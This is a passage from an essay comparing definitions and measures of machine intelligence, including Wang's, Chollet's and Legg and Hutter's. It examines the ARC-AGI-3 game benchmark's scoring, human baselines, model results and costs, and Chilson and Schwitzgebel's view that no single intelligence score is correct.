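Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, defends the same verdict with a simpler argument. Xu takes it as an axiom that an intelligent system must be able to learn. A calculator is therefore "not intelligent at all", while a microbe may be intelligent if it can learn.

Xu argues that arithmetic is a skill, and that intelligence is what acquires skills. A calculator has the skill, but people acquired it and built it in. This is Xu's answer to people who would call a calculator intelligent because it surpasses us at something only human minds used to do.

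Xu's definition of intelligence is more lenient than Wang's, because it requires only limited resources, not insufficient ones. Ordinary machine learning therefore counts, although Xu says a typical system shows intelligence only during training, not once it is in use. This is consistent, since a system can keep its skills after it stops learning. The distinction is harder to apply to a language model, which can pick up a made-up rule from a conversation and follow it without further training. We could call that learning, or the use of a skill it acquired earlier.

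For *general* intelligence, Xu adds that the environment must be open. A system with limited resources will always run short of knowledge and resources in an open environment, so Xu considers this definition almost equivalent to Wang's.

Under both definitions, it also makes sense that people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Wang calls this "just fair" in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, though many AI researchers complain that it is unfair. When nobody knows how to make a computer play chess, finding a way takes intelligence. Once programmers have an algorithm and a fast enough computer, the machine has sufficient knowledge and resources, and computation is enough. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, a reply to Wang's paper in the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Thórisson (2020) separates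 intelligent systems from mere software by whether they can create new programs for themselves. Traditional software can't, so it doesn't count as intelligent, whatever it can do.

This answers the worry that no machine would ever count as intelligent because people would disqualify each task once a machine mastered it. Wang judges a machine by how it came to master the task. A machine that learned chess from its own experience would get credit for the learning, and would remain intelligent as long as it could keep learning.

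The word "capacity" matters in Wang's definition. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, another of the replies, Rapaport reports Daniel Schlegel's remark that without this word, an action would stop being intelligent as soon as it no longer required adaptation. Shukla's multiplication may be close to automatic now, but Shukla still has the capacity to learn other things.

### The answer to Legg and Hutter

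Legg and Hutter used their example of a rat with human abilities to argue that Wang's definition wrongly includes resource limits. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang replies that systems with limited and unlimited resources "have fundamentally different properties", whichever of them deserves to be called intelligent. A limited system need not become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. On this view, practical systems should not try to approximate AIXI, because it leaves out the resource limits that real minds have to deal with. Wang also observes that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, explicit or implicit, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does.

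Wang is right that a limited system need not converge on an unlimited one as its resources grow, because whether it does depends on its design. A noughts-and-crosses program that looks as far ahead as time allows does converge, since it will play perfectly once it can look nine moves ahead. But someone who plays chess by recognising familiar patterns would not necessarily start checking every possibility if they had a thousand years for each move.

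A system with unlimited resources would not necessarily lack intelligence. AIXI never runs short of computing power, but it starts with no knowledge of its environment and has to learn from experience. Wang's definition requires a shortage of both knowledge and computing power, so it excludes AIXI along with the calculator, even though AIXI learns and the calculator doesn't. Legg and Hutter's objection to excluding AIXI still seems reasonable.

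The disagreement matters less in practice, because nobody will ever build AIXI. An open world can always produce a task too big for a real machine, so the machine's resources would be insufficient even with a million times more memory.

The rat is a bigger problem for Wang's definition than his reply suggests. The definition requires a system to work with limited resources but doesn't divide anything by them, so the rat seems to get no bonus for its small brain. But *A General Theory of Intelligence* also says that, all else being equal, a system that uses its resources more efficiently is more intelligent. A rat that matched human abilities with a much smaller brain would then apparently rank above a human, which is the result Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

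### The best program for the machine

Russell's idea of judging a program by how well it does on a particular computer, which Orseau and Ring borrowed, puts resource limits to a different use. Russell and the computer scientist Devika Subramanian gave it a formal treatment in 1995 under the name bounded optimality. The bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E, U), over every program l that the machine M can run

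E is a set of environments, U is a rule for scoring what happens in them, and V is the machine's expected score when it runs program l in those environments. "Argmax" means that l* is the program with the highest V. The environment keeps changing while the machine calculates, so a quick, rough program can score higher than a careful one that takes too long.

Since the best program is usually too hard to find, Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as the best program does on the original machine, for all sufficiently complex problems.

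A calculator can be bounded optimal. Suppose every environment in E shows two five-digit numbers and gives one point if the right product appears within a second. The HP-35 can display all ten digits of the product, and if the user's typing time doesn't count, it scores every time, so no program on any machine could do better. The calculator works within strict limits on time and memory, but those limits don't make it more general, because the environments involve only multiplication.

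Even a wider set of environments might not change the result. If E also included finding typos and escaping from mazes, the best program that fits in the HP-35's 768 instructions might still be one that only multiplies. The calculator would then be bounded optimal while failing most of the tasks, because the standard compares its program only with other programs for the same machine. A laptop program that could do 90% of the tasks would not be bounded optimal if a better program for the laptop existed. An engineer can use the standard to judge whether a machine could do better with different software, but not to judge which of two machines is more intelligent.

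Wang considers Russell's work an advance on Simon's, but says it still doesn't assume insufficient knowledge and resources. Bounded optimality selects the best program from a given set, whereas Wang's system, NARS, has to work out how to handle each problem as it arises, under time pressure it can't predict. Wang also requires openness, which rules out a world that contains only sums. However, his definition deliberately leaves out results, which bounded optimality takes into account.

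### Is trying enough?

Wang says adaptation means "the attempt, not the consequence". The philosopher David Hume argued that past experience can't guarantee anything about the future, and Wang concludes that even a sensible adjustment may turn out badly. By Wang's definition, a shopkeeper who orders more umbrellas after three wet summers is adapting even if the fourth summer is dry, because the order made sense given the shopkeeper's past experience.

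Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree that coping with scarcity is a key sign of intelligence, but want success at tasks, and the difficulty of those tasks, to count for more. They describe two kinds of system that Wang's definition might leave out. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. Bees come close to this in navigation, because they can use landmarks, the sun's position, polarised light on cloudy days and a record of their own movements. A "Fragile Genius" does something brilliant but copes badly with scarcity, like a composer of dazzling symphonies who can't reliably get fed or dressed. Crosby and Shevlin think most of us are Fragile Geniuses, since we would struggle to find food or build a shelter without other people's technology and knowledge.

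The composer seems the weaker example, because nobody has a procedure for writing a great symphony, so a composer usually works with insufficient knowledge. The expert is a harder case for Wang. He could reply that bees lack knowledge in other parts of their lives, but Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this and imagine an expert with plenty of knowledge and resources in every domain. By Wang's definition, this expert would have no intelligence, although it could do almost anything anyone asked.

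Giving more weight to success would allow such an expert to qualify, but the calculator could then qualify again too. Crosby and Shevlin say that an expert's resilience is hard-won and depends on heavy investment. The bee inherited much of its equipment from evolution, so the investment apparently doesn't have to be the expert's own, and the calculator's engineers also invested a good deal. The calculator is still a poor example of a Resilient Expert, because it has one narrow set of methods and nothing to fall back on. But that excludes it for its narrow range of abilities, and Crosby and Shevlin don't say how wide the range has to be.

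Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, objects that Wang's definition can't be understood on its own. "Adapt to its environment" doesn't imply anything about beliefs, tasks or problems, and readers learn what "insufficient" means only from the two and a half pages of explanation that follow. Stone says this violates Wang's own requirement that a good definition be exact. Most short definitions need some explanation, but the objection matters for the calculator because someone who read "insufficient" as "limited" could easily conclude that a calculator meets half of the definition.

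Rapaport complains that Wang sets out to define *artificial* intelligence but defines only intelligence. He also questions Wang's sharp distinction between intelligence and computation. AI researchers have long used heuristics, which Rapaport describes as algorithms that solve a slightly different problem whose answer is good enough for the original one. A fixed program can therefore produce a good-enough answer when it can't find a perfect one. Wang accepts that NARS itself runs on algorithms, but says they govern how it learns and reasons and don't prescribe a solution to any particular problem. This defence works, but it makes the distinction depend on what we count as one problem, because a learning program may be as predictable as a calculator if we treat its entire history as the input.

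Thórisson considers Wang's definition of intelligence the most important so far, but thinks "adaptation" needs a qualification, since even sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. He would add that the adaptation must be "discretionarily constrained", meaning that an intelligent system should be able to work under conditions that it or someone else chooses to impose, such as doing the dishes before noon or without breaking any.

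These changes don't settle whether a system could adapt constantly and still perform badly. A machine could revise its method after every sum, always for reasons that fit its past experience, and be no better after a million sums than it was at the start. If it also met Wang's three requirements, his definition would seem to count it as intelligent. Xu's would not, because it requires a system's performance to tend to improve when its environment is fairly stable, and arithmetic is very stable. Xu's rule seems better because it requires a system to learn when there is something to learn, without counting one dry summer against the shopkeeper.

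Even so, a machine that went from no correct answers to 2% after a million sums would satisfy Xu's rule and have a steeper slope than a calculator that was always right. Few people would be impressed, especially if sums were all it could learn. Wang recommends dynamic tests, which measure how fast a system's results improve, and wants them to cover varied tasks. He doesn't expect any single test to be conclusive, because every choice of problems introduces some bias.

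## Efficiency in learning, compared with people

Wang considers how fast a system improves, but not how much it knew at the start or how much practice it needed. The AI researcher François Chollet accounts for both in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, and treats built-in knowledge and practice as resources it uses to do so. Chollet keeps people as the point of comparison, whereas Yudkowsky, like Legg and Hutter, wanted a measure that did not refer to them.

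### Skill that developers can buy

Like Wang and Xu, Chollet doesn't count skill that engineers built in as a sign of a machine's intelligence. He has the same objection to skill that comes from heavy training, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like by giving a system so many examples that hardly anything in the test is new to it. In both cases a high score mostly reflects the developers' work. He says that a sorting program proved correct isn't generalising when it sorts a new list, because neither the program nor its author faced any uncertainty about how to do it. The same is true of a calculator that multiplies a pair of numbers for the first time.

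People also need practice to acquire skill. Shukla practiced for thousands of hours to set the record, and by Chollet's reasoning the time this took is better evidence of Shukla's intelligence than the record itself. A child who reached the same speed in two years instead of eight would be the more efficient learner, at least if both had started with the same knowledge.

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

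intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Skill is how well the system does the task after training. The other three quantities are shares of the solution, whose size is the length of the shortest program for it, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. Prior knowledge is the share the system has at the start, and experience is the share that training supplies. Generalisation difficulty is the share a system would still lack even if it had learned the training examples perfectly. The full version also averages over the different training a system might get, and the evaluator can give some tasks more weight.

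Suppose two people learn a card game until they play equally well. Each starts with a quarter of what a good player needs, gets another quarter from the practice hands, and has to work out the remaining half. One learns from seeing each hand once, and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 1. The other keeps forgetting and has to see every hand three times, which raises the experience to 0.75 and lowers the score to 0.5 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.5.

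A calculator has a skill of 1 at multiplication and needs no experience. Its prior knowledge is also 1, because the whole method is built in, and its generalisation difficulty is 0, because nothing is left to work out. Its score for multiplication is therefore 1 × 0 ÷ (1 + 0) = 0. It has no skill at other tasks, so its average is also 0. It would earn a point for fast arithmetic on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, but on Chollet's measure it would score 0 even if its engineers built in perfect methods for a thousand other tasks.

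Crosby and Shevlin's imaginary expert, which never needs to learn, scores zero here, just as it had no intelligence under Wang's definition. Chollet could say that the expert's designers were the intelligent ones. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The expert is a good reason for that doubt, since it could do almost anything people asked.

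Chollet's formula counts information but not computation, time, energy or risk, although he mentions efficiency in each of these as a possible addition. A learner that thinks about one example for a century can therefore outscore a learner that needs two examples and a minute.

### Why Chollet keeps people in the measure

Chollet doesn't think any system is general in an absolute sense. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, for example, but much worse at finding the longest route. He takes this as a sign that human intelligence is specialised for the kinds of problem people meet. Anyone designing a test of general intelligence therefore has to choose a range of tasks, and he thinks the human range is the sensible choice because it is the only one we know well enough to build tests for. Legg and Hutter made a comparable but less visible choice when they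 picked a reference machine.

Chollet also wants comparisons to be fair. The formula divides by prior knowledge, so an evaluator needs to know what each system started with, but nobody can measure in bits what a person is born knowing. Chollet avoids the problem by using tasks that require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which nearly everyone has from early childhood. It includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, and that some things pursue goals. If everyone taking the test has this knowledge and nothing else would help, differences in prior knowledge should matter little. *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)* (2020), a summary of the paper, adds that such tests let developers be explicit about what they have built in.

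Language models are trained on far more text than any person reads, so their prior knowledge is not equal to ours. Test designers can only choose tasks that make the extra knowledge less useful, and this has proved difficult. Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles in which the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The puzzles take people about 30 seconds on average, and those in a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, take about five minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has now scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

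Some of this success may come from extensive training on similar puzzles rather than efficient learning. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, describes giving puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with numbers in place of colours. The foundation didn't say which number meant which colour, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the usual code for these puzzles. The model had apparently seen many of them in training. The foundation believes developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, whether or not they mean to target the test.

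### Games without instructions

The foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with 135 short video games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player the goal or what the keys do. An easy first level teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine it with new ones. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, so a large vocabulary or a calculator would not help.

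The designers treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They published 25 of the games and kept the other 110 private so that developers can't train on them.

The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. Most had about 20 minutes for each game before a tester prompted them to stop, and each person saw a game only once. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

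Players score well by using few moves. *ARC-AGI-3* lists several resources that an intelligent system might save, including data, time, computation and risk, and calls it an "opinionated decision" to replace them all with one number. This number is *action efficiency*, or how few moves a system needs to solve a task it has not seen before. For each level, the score is

level score = (moves in the human baseline ÷ the machine's moves)², up to a maximum of 115%

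If the human baseline is 10 moves, a machine that also takes 10 scores 100%. One that takes 20 scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In practice the last machine would get nothing, because the foundation stops a machine once it has used five times as many moves as the baseline. The lowest score for finishing a level is therefore 4%. A machine that takes 5 moves would score 400% without the cap, but gets 115%. (The formula printed in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text and ARC Prize's current scoring rules both give 115%.)

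Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the sixth a weight of 6, out of a total of 21. A machine that finishes the first five levels and fails the last can score at most 15 ÷ 21, or 71%. A game's score can't exceed 100%, and the final result is the average across all games.

### Thinking is free

The score counts only moves that affect the game. A machine can reason for an hour before each move, or imagine thousands of moves and reject them all, without lowering its score. The game doesn't change until the player acts, so thinking faster doesn't itself raise the score, just as in Legg and Hutter's formula. But a machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person can do a million times as much planning before each move in the same amount of time.

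Once a machine knows the rules of a game, it can use brute force to some extent, but it can only discover those rules by making moves. The number of moves is therefore a rough measure of what Chollet calls experience, though his formula includes only relevant information, while every move in the games counts equally.

The move count also includes moves that a player would need even with perfect knowledge. Suppose a level takes at least 15 moves, and the human baseline is 20 because people use 5 to find out how it works. A machine that uses 15 moves to explore takes 30 in total and scores (20 ÷ 30)² = 44%, although it needed three times as much exploration as people did. On a level like this, the score understates the difference in learning.

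People could also think between moves for as long as the time limit allowed. They had little financial reason to save moves, because the foundation paid them an extra $5 for each game they finished, however many moves it took. A machine that doesn't get impatient has some advantage here that is unrelated to learning.

### The second-best player and the median player

According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human baseline for each level at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100%. The foundation revised both rules in April 2026. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the second-best result sometimes depended on luck, because an early choice could prevent a player from reaching the lowest number of moves. The cap also meant that a player who fell short of the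 baseline on one level would score below 100% overall, even after easily beating it on every other level. The baseline is now the median player, and a very good result on one level can partly make up for a bad result on another.

The median covers only the people who finished the level. If four finish, the baseline is the third-best result, and if two finish, it is the slower of the two. Twelve people tried the public game sp80 and only two completed it, so the other ten have no effect on the baseline for its last level. Over all 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one.

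The difference between the two rules is small for weak players and can be large for strong ones. Suppose the second-best person finishes a level in 10 moves and the median person in 15. Ignoring the cut-off, a machine that takes 100 moves would score 1% under the launch rule and just over 2% under the new one. A machine that takes 15 moves would go from 44% to 100%. ARC Prize puts the overall effect at about half a percentage point, but that figure is little help in converting the score of a machine that plays about as well as people.

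Scores below 1% in March can be compared with later ones because they would be tiny under either rule. But the published totals are not enough to work out what a machine that now scores 99% would have scored at launch. Even the early scores don't fully isolate the effect of the change. The Decoder gives 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.26% for GPT-5.4 at launch, while the technical report, revised in April, gives 0.4% and 0.2%. The new rule can't lower a score, so GPT-5.4's drop must have another cause, such as a different run. The foundation also changed its instructions to models around June, as ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* notes, and did not retest earlier models.

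### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

Every leading model that the foundation tested in March scored below 1%. In May GPT-5.5 still managed only 0.43%, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports. Progress was then very fast:

| 2026 | Model | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | Official |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official |
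| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | With OpenAI's memory features |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not stated |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't give the set-up. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so it probably shows each model's best result with any permitted set-up. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at the earlier puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games.

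The two results for GPT-6 Astra differ because of what the model could remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official set-up discarded a model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. When the record grew too long, the oldest moves were also deleted. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

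Chollet accepted much of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he told critics that settings are fair if the provider didn't develop them for the test and offers them to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different providers creates a "potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

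ARC Prize now tests models in two set-ups, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results for Astra. In the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level, including "none", so memory evidently mattered more than extra reasoning.

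At the highest effort in this second set-up, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded. Instead, it found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. If that pattern holds, counting moves adds less than the designers had hoped to a record of which levels a machine finishes.

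TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had the memory features. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months. TNW also objects that OpenAI sells a model, while the 99.9% came from a model plus the software around it.

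That objection is reasonable for comparing models, and the standard set-up suits that purpose. The memory features seem fairer for comparing a machine with people. The human players had no notepad, but they didn't forget their plans after every move. OpenAI's features also contain no advice about the games, and TNW acknowledges that any developer can use them.

Researchers at Duke University built software that does contain such advice, designed around a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation says it doesn't want to measure the human intelligence that went into such software. Chollet had earlier objected to crediting a system for skill that its developers supplied.

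### What a game costs

Astra is about twice as efficient as the human baseline in moves but far less efficient in money. The run with the 51.7% saving in moves cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games in the set that the foundation uses to test commercial models. Human players got $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished. If they finish 42% of their attempts, as people did on the public games, each completed game costs about $35 in pay.

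ARC Prize argues that this still overstates the human cost, because most of the fee pays people for their time and willingness to come. It suggests that the brain's energy use is a closer comparison. A 20-watt brain uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in 90 minutes, which costs 0.6 cents at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, or 0.067 cents a game.

| Resource for each game | People | GPT-6 Astra | Who used less |
|---|---|---|---|
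| Moves | The human baseline | 51.7% fewer per level | Astra |
| Money paid | $12.78, plus $5 if they finish | About $315 | People |
| Electricity | 0.067 cents, for the brain alone | Not published | Almost certainly people |

Astra's $315 is a retail price, while the brain's 0.067 cents covers only electricity, so the ratio between them, about 470,000, doesn't compare like with like. ARC Prize uses the prices that AI companies charge their customers, which have to cover chips, buildings and staff as well as power. A person's wage is a better match for a retail price, and Astra cost about nine times as much as a person per completed game. To compare energy use, we would need to know how much electricity Astra used. If only 1% of the price went on electricity, Astra would have used about 4,700 times as much energy as a brain.

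Whether people are cheaper depends on the test as well as the resource. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.90 a task, while people were paid $5 a task plus an attendance fee. The price of playing ARC-AGI-3 can probably fall a long way too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho with a reported score of 100% on the 25 public games for $2,986, or $119 a game. Tycho has special software for building and testing a model of each game, so its result isn't comparable with Astra's.

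Astra's costs show that saving one resource can save another. With the memory features, its runs cost the least at the highest reasoning effort and steadily more as the effort fell, reaching $23,457 with no reasoning. More thought per move probably lowered the total cost by avoiding wasted moves. Even so, all of Astra's runs cost more than the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so Astra would have had no score if the foundation had enforced that limit as part of the test.

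ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against its cost, and describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". But the score itself is based only on moves, so a reader who sees "100%" without the plot can't tell how much it cost to achieve. None of these figures includes the cost of training the model or raising the human player.

### Objections to the score

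Critics at launch, and also The Decoder, objected that the scores of 100% for people and below 1% for machines were on different scales. The human score meant that somebody could finish each game, while the mach ​ines' score was the square of their efficiency relative to a very good player's. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the current rule, which is above GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with memory features but well below 100%.

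The average tester may also be below Astra's 62.7% in the standard set-up, but that score comes from private games. ARC Prize's technical report describes these as much harder than the public games, while its testing policy describes them as easier.

Switching to a median baseline answers part of the complaint. Chollet also defended the original baseline, arguing that the second-best player was an ordinary person and still far from perfect. Both replies are reasonable but incomplete. The early scores showed that people were much better than machines at these games, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the formula.

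Squaring the ratio makes any gap look larger. A machine that finishes every level in twice as many moves as people has learned every game, and many people would be surprised to see it score 25%. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a plain ratio would give it 50%, which is too generous to a system that wastes so many moves, and that the score should discourage blind trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3* adapted the idea from a robot navigation measure that rewards both reaching the goal and taking a short path. That explains why the score counts efficiency, but not why the ratio should be squared. Cubing it would be just as easy to defend and would give the same machine 12.5%.

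The cap now matters more than the squaring. The designers added it so that one lucky shortcut would not dominate a game. But because a game's score can't exceed 100%, a machine that matches the median player on every level gets the same total as one that needs half as many moves. GPT-6.2 scored 100%, so no later model can score higher.

### Why the organisers don't call it AGI

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra learned the games as efficiently as a human can, by the foundation's measure. OpenAI announced the start of an AGI era when it launched the model. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, replied that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

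One reason ARC Prize gives is that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world lacks. "Any skill" includes many that no grid of coloured cells can test, such as calming an angry customer or running a laboratory. The foundation also expects a future AGI to solve the games in the standard set-up, where Astra still failed many of them.

The foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, although its refusal to treat success at the games as proof could look like another case of people moving the standard once a machine has met it. It also openly calls the gap between machines and people a moving target. Chollet argued in March that any true AGI would eventually solve the games, because ordinary people can, but it doesn't follow that anything that solves them is an AGI. The organisers can also name what the games leave out, which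 makes their refusal more convincing than a simple change of mind, but they don't yet have a test for it.

The foundation is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. A human baseline for either would be hard to collect. The foundation could ask almost anyone in San Francisco to try an unfamiliar game for 20 minutes, but few of those people could invent something important in a 90-minute session.

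## General intelligence as a profile without a single score

ARC Prize had to explain how a machine could match people at all of ARC Prize's games and still fall short of general intelligence. Some philosophers think this is puzzling only if intelligence is a single quantity, like height. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no single score for intelligence is correct, whether it comes from a comparison with people or from a formula that leaves people out.

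### A line with people in the middle

They criticise what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent things, at least roughly, from least to most intelligent. Narrow systems are at the bottom, AGI is near the human level, and superintelligence, which beats people at practically everything, is at the top. People often assume this model without stating it. For example, a forecast that machine intelligence will grow exponentially makes sense only if every machine has a position on one scale. A calculator ranks below people on that scale even though it beats them at arithmetic, because it can do so little else.

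Chilson and Schwitzgebel have three complaints about "human-level" as a point on the line. It shifts, because people revise it when a machine reaches it, as they did with chess. It is also vague. Researchers could list every kind of mental task, weight each one, test a system on all of them and combine the results, perhaps with a penalty for failing at anything important. They might arrive at an intelligence of 3.56, but another method, about as plausible, would give a very different number. Finally, it is arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so it is unclear why people should set the standard rather than apes.

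The complaint that the standard shifts is the easiest to answer, because evaluators can write down a fixed standard, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their ten abilities. An employer could answer the complaint about apes by saying that apes aren't candidates for the job. Vagueness is harder to fix, because a human baseline doesn't determine how much memory should count relative to reasoning. Leaving people out of the measure doesn't solve this problem, since Legg and Hutter's weights for simple and complex environments depend on the choice of reference machine.

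Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that the abilities belong together. Picking out the objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to make machines do it. It isn't obvious that vision and skill at word puzzles are parts of one thing, but leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what minds do.

They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but it doesn't sum performance across environments into a single score. Generality is then a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions, and human intelligence is only partly general. Most of our plans would fail in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust, for example.

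### Savants and strange minds

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, uses the term "savant systems" for machines that are far better than people at some things and much worse at others. Her examples are chatbots, which could write fluently about almost anything but struggled to count. Schneider distinguishes them from "strict AGI", a machine that behaves like a normal person on ordinary mental tasks. A chatbot would have to become worse at many things to fit that description. A humanlike machine might therefore never appear as a warning that superintelligence is near.

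This would be true even if the linear model were right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that hikers can pass the three-quarter mark of a mountain by different paths, and that a machine could similarly pass the overall human level without ever resembling a person. They go further and deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use their own term, "strange intelligence", for intelligence with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike ours. Strangeness depends on who is judging, and to humans an octopus is stranger than a dog. Intelligence can also be strange within a single ability, such as recognizing images. Researchers can make a program mislabel a photograph absurdly by altering it too slightly for anyone to see. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features that people can't see, although critics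 had taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a machine has little general intelligence, and that one excellent result, such as a high IQ score, doesn't show that it has much. The second point applies to the calculator, which excels only at arithmetic. The first point applies to isolated mistakes, and a system that fails at hundreds of unrelated simple tasks has more than a blind spot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this, and say chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

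### Two systems and four tasks

A small example shows how much can depend on the weights. The scores are percentages of full marks:

| Task | System A | System B | Equal weights | A software company's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer science questions | 90 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Write working code | 80 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Calm an angry customer | 50 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Find a room in an unfamiliar building | 20 | 90 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
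| **Total for A** | | | **60** | **72** |
| **Total for B** | | | **70** | **64** |

B is ahead with equal weights, and A is ahead with the company's weights. Equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how someone divided up the tasks. If the list had physics, chemistry and biology in place of science, and each system did equally well in all three, equal weights would put A ahead by 70 to 67.

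Ranking two systems by a single score requires weighting the tasks, unless one system is at least as good as the other at all of them. System A's lead over system B is Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight of task i and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two systems' scores on it. If A is at least as good as B at every task, no term is negative, so A can't fall behind under any weights. If each system is better at something, A leads under some weights and B under others.

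Even the scores for a single task involve a choice of scale. Raising a score from 50 to 60 out of 100 removes a fifth of the errors, while raising it from 80 to 90 adds the same number of points but halves the errors. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* similarly describes two well-known graphs of AI progress as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. An index from the research organisation Epoch AI rises in roughly a straight line, while time horizons rise exponentially. The choice of scale does not change which system is ahead if one is at least as good as the other at every task.

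The calculator scores zero on all four tasks, so A and B both beat it under any weights. Suppose the list also included arithmetic, with 100 for the calculator and 70 for B. B would no longer match or beat the calculator on every task. But if the other four tasks shared the remaining weight equally, B would total 70 however much arithmetic counted, and the calculator would overtake it only if arithmetic made up more than 70% of the test, which hardly anyone would choose. People who disagree about weights can therefore agree that the calculator comes last, even if they can't agree whether A or B comes first.

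### Are people general?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, denies that people have general intelligence. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), he imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks the AI to multiply 317 by 913, and it fails. The company explains that most people can't do this either.

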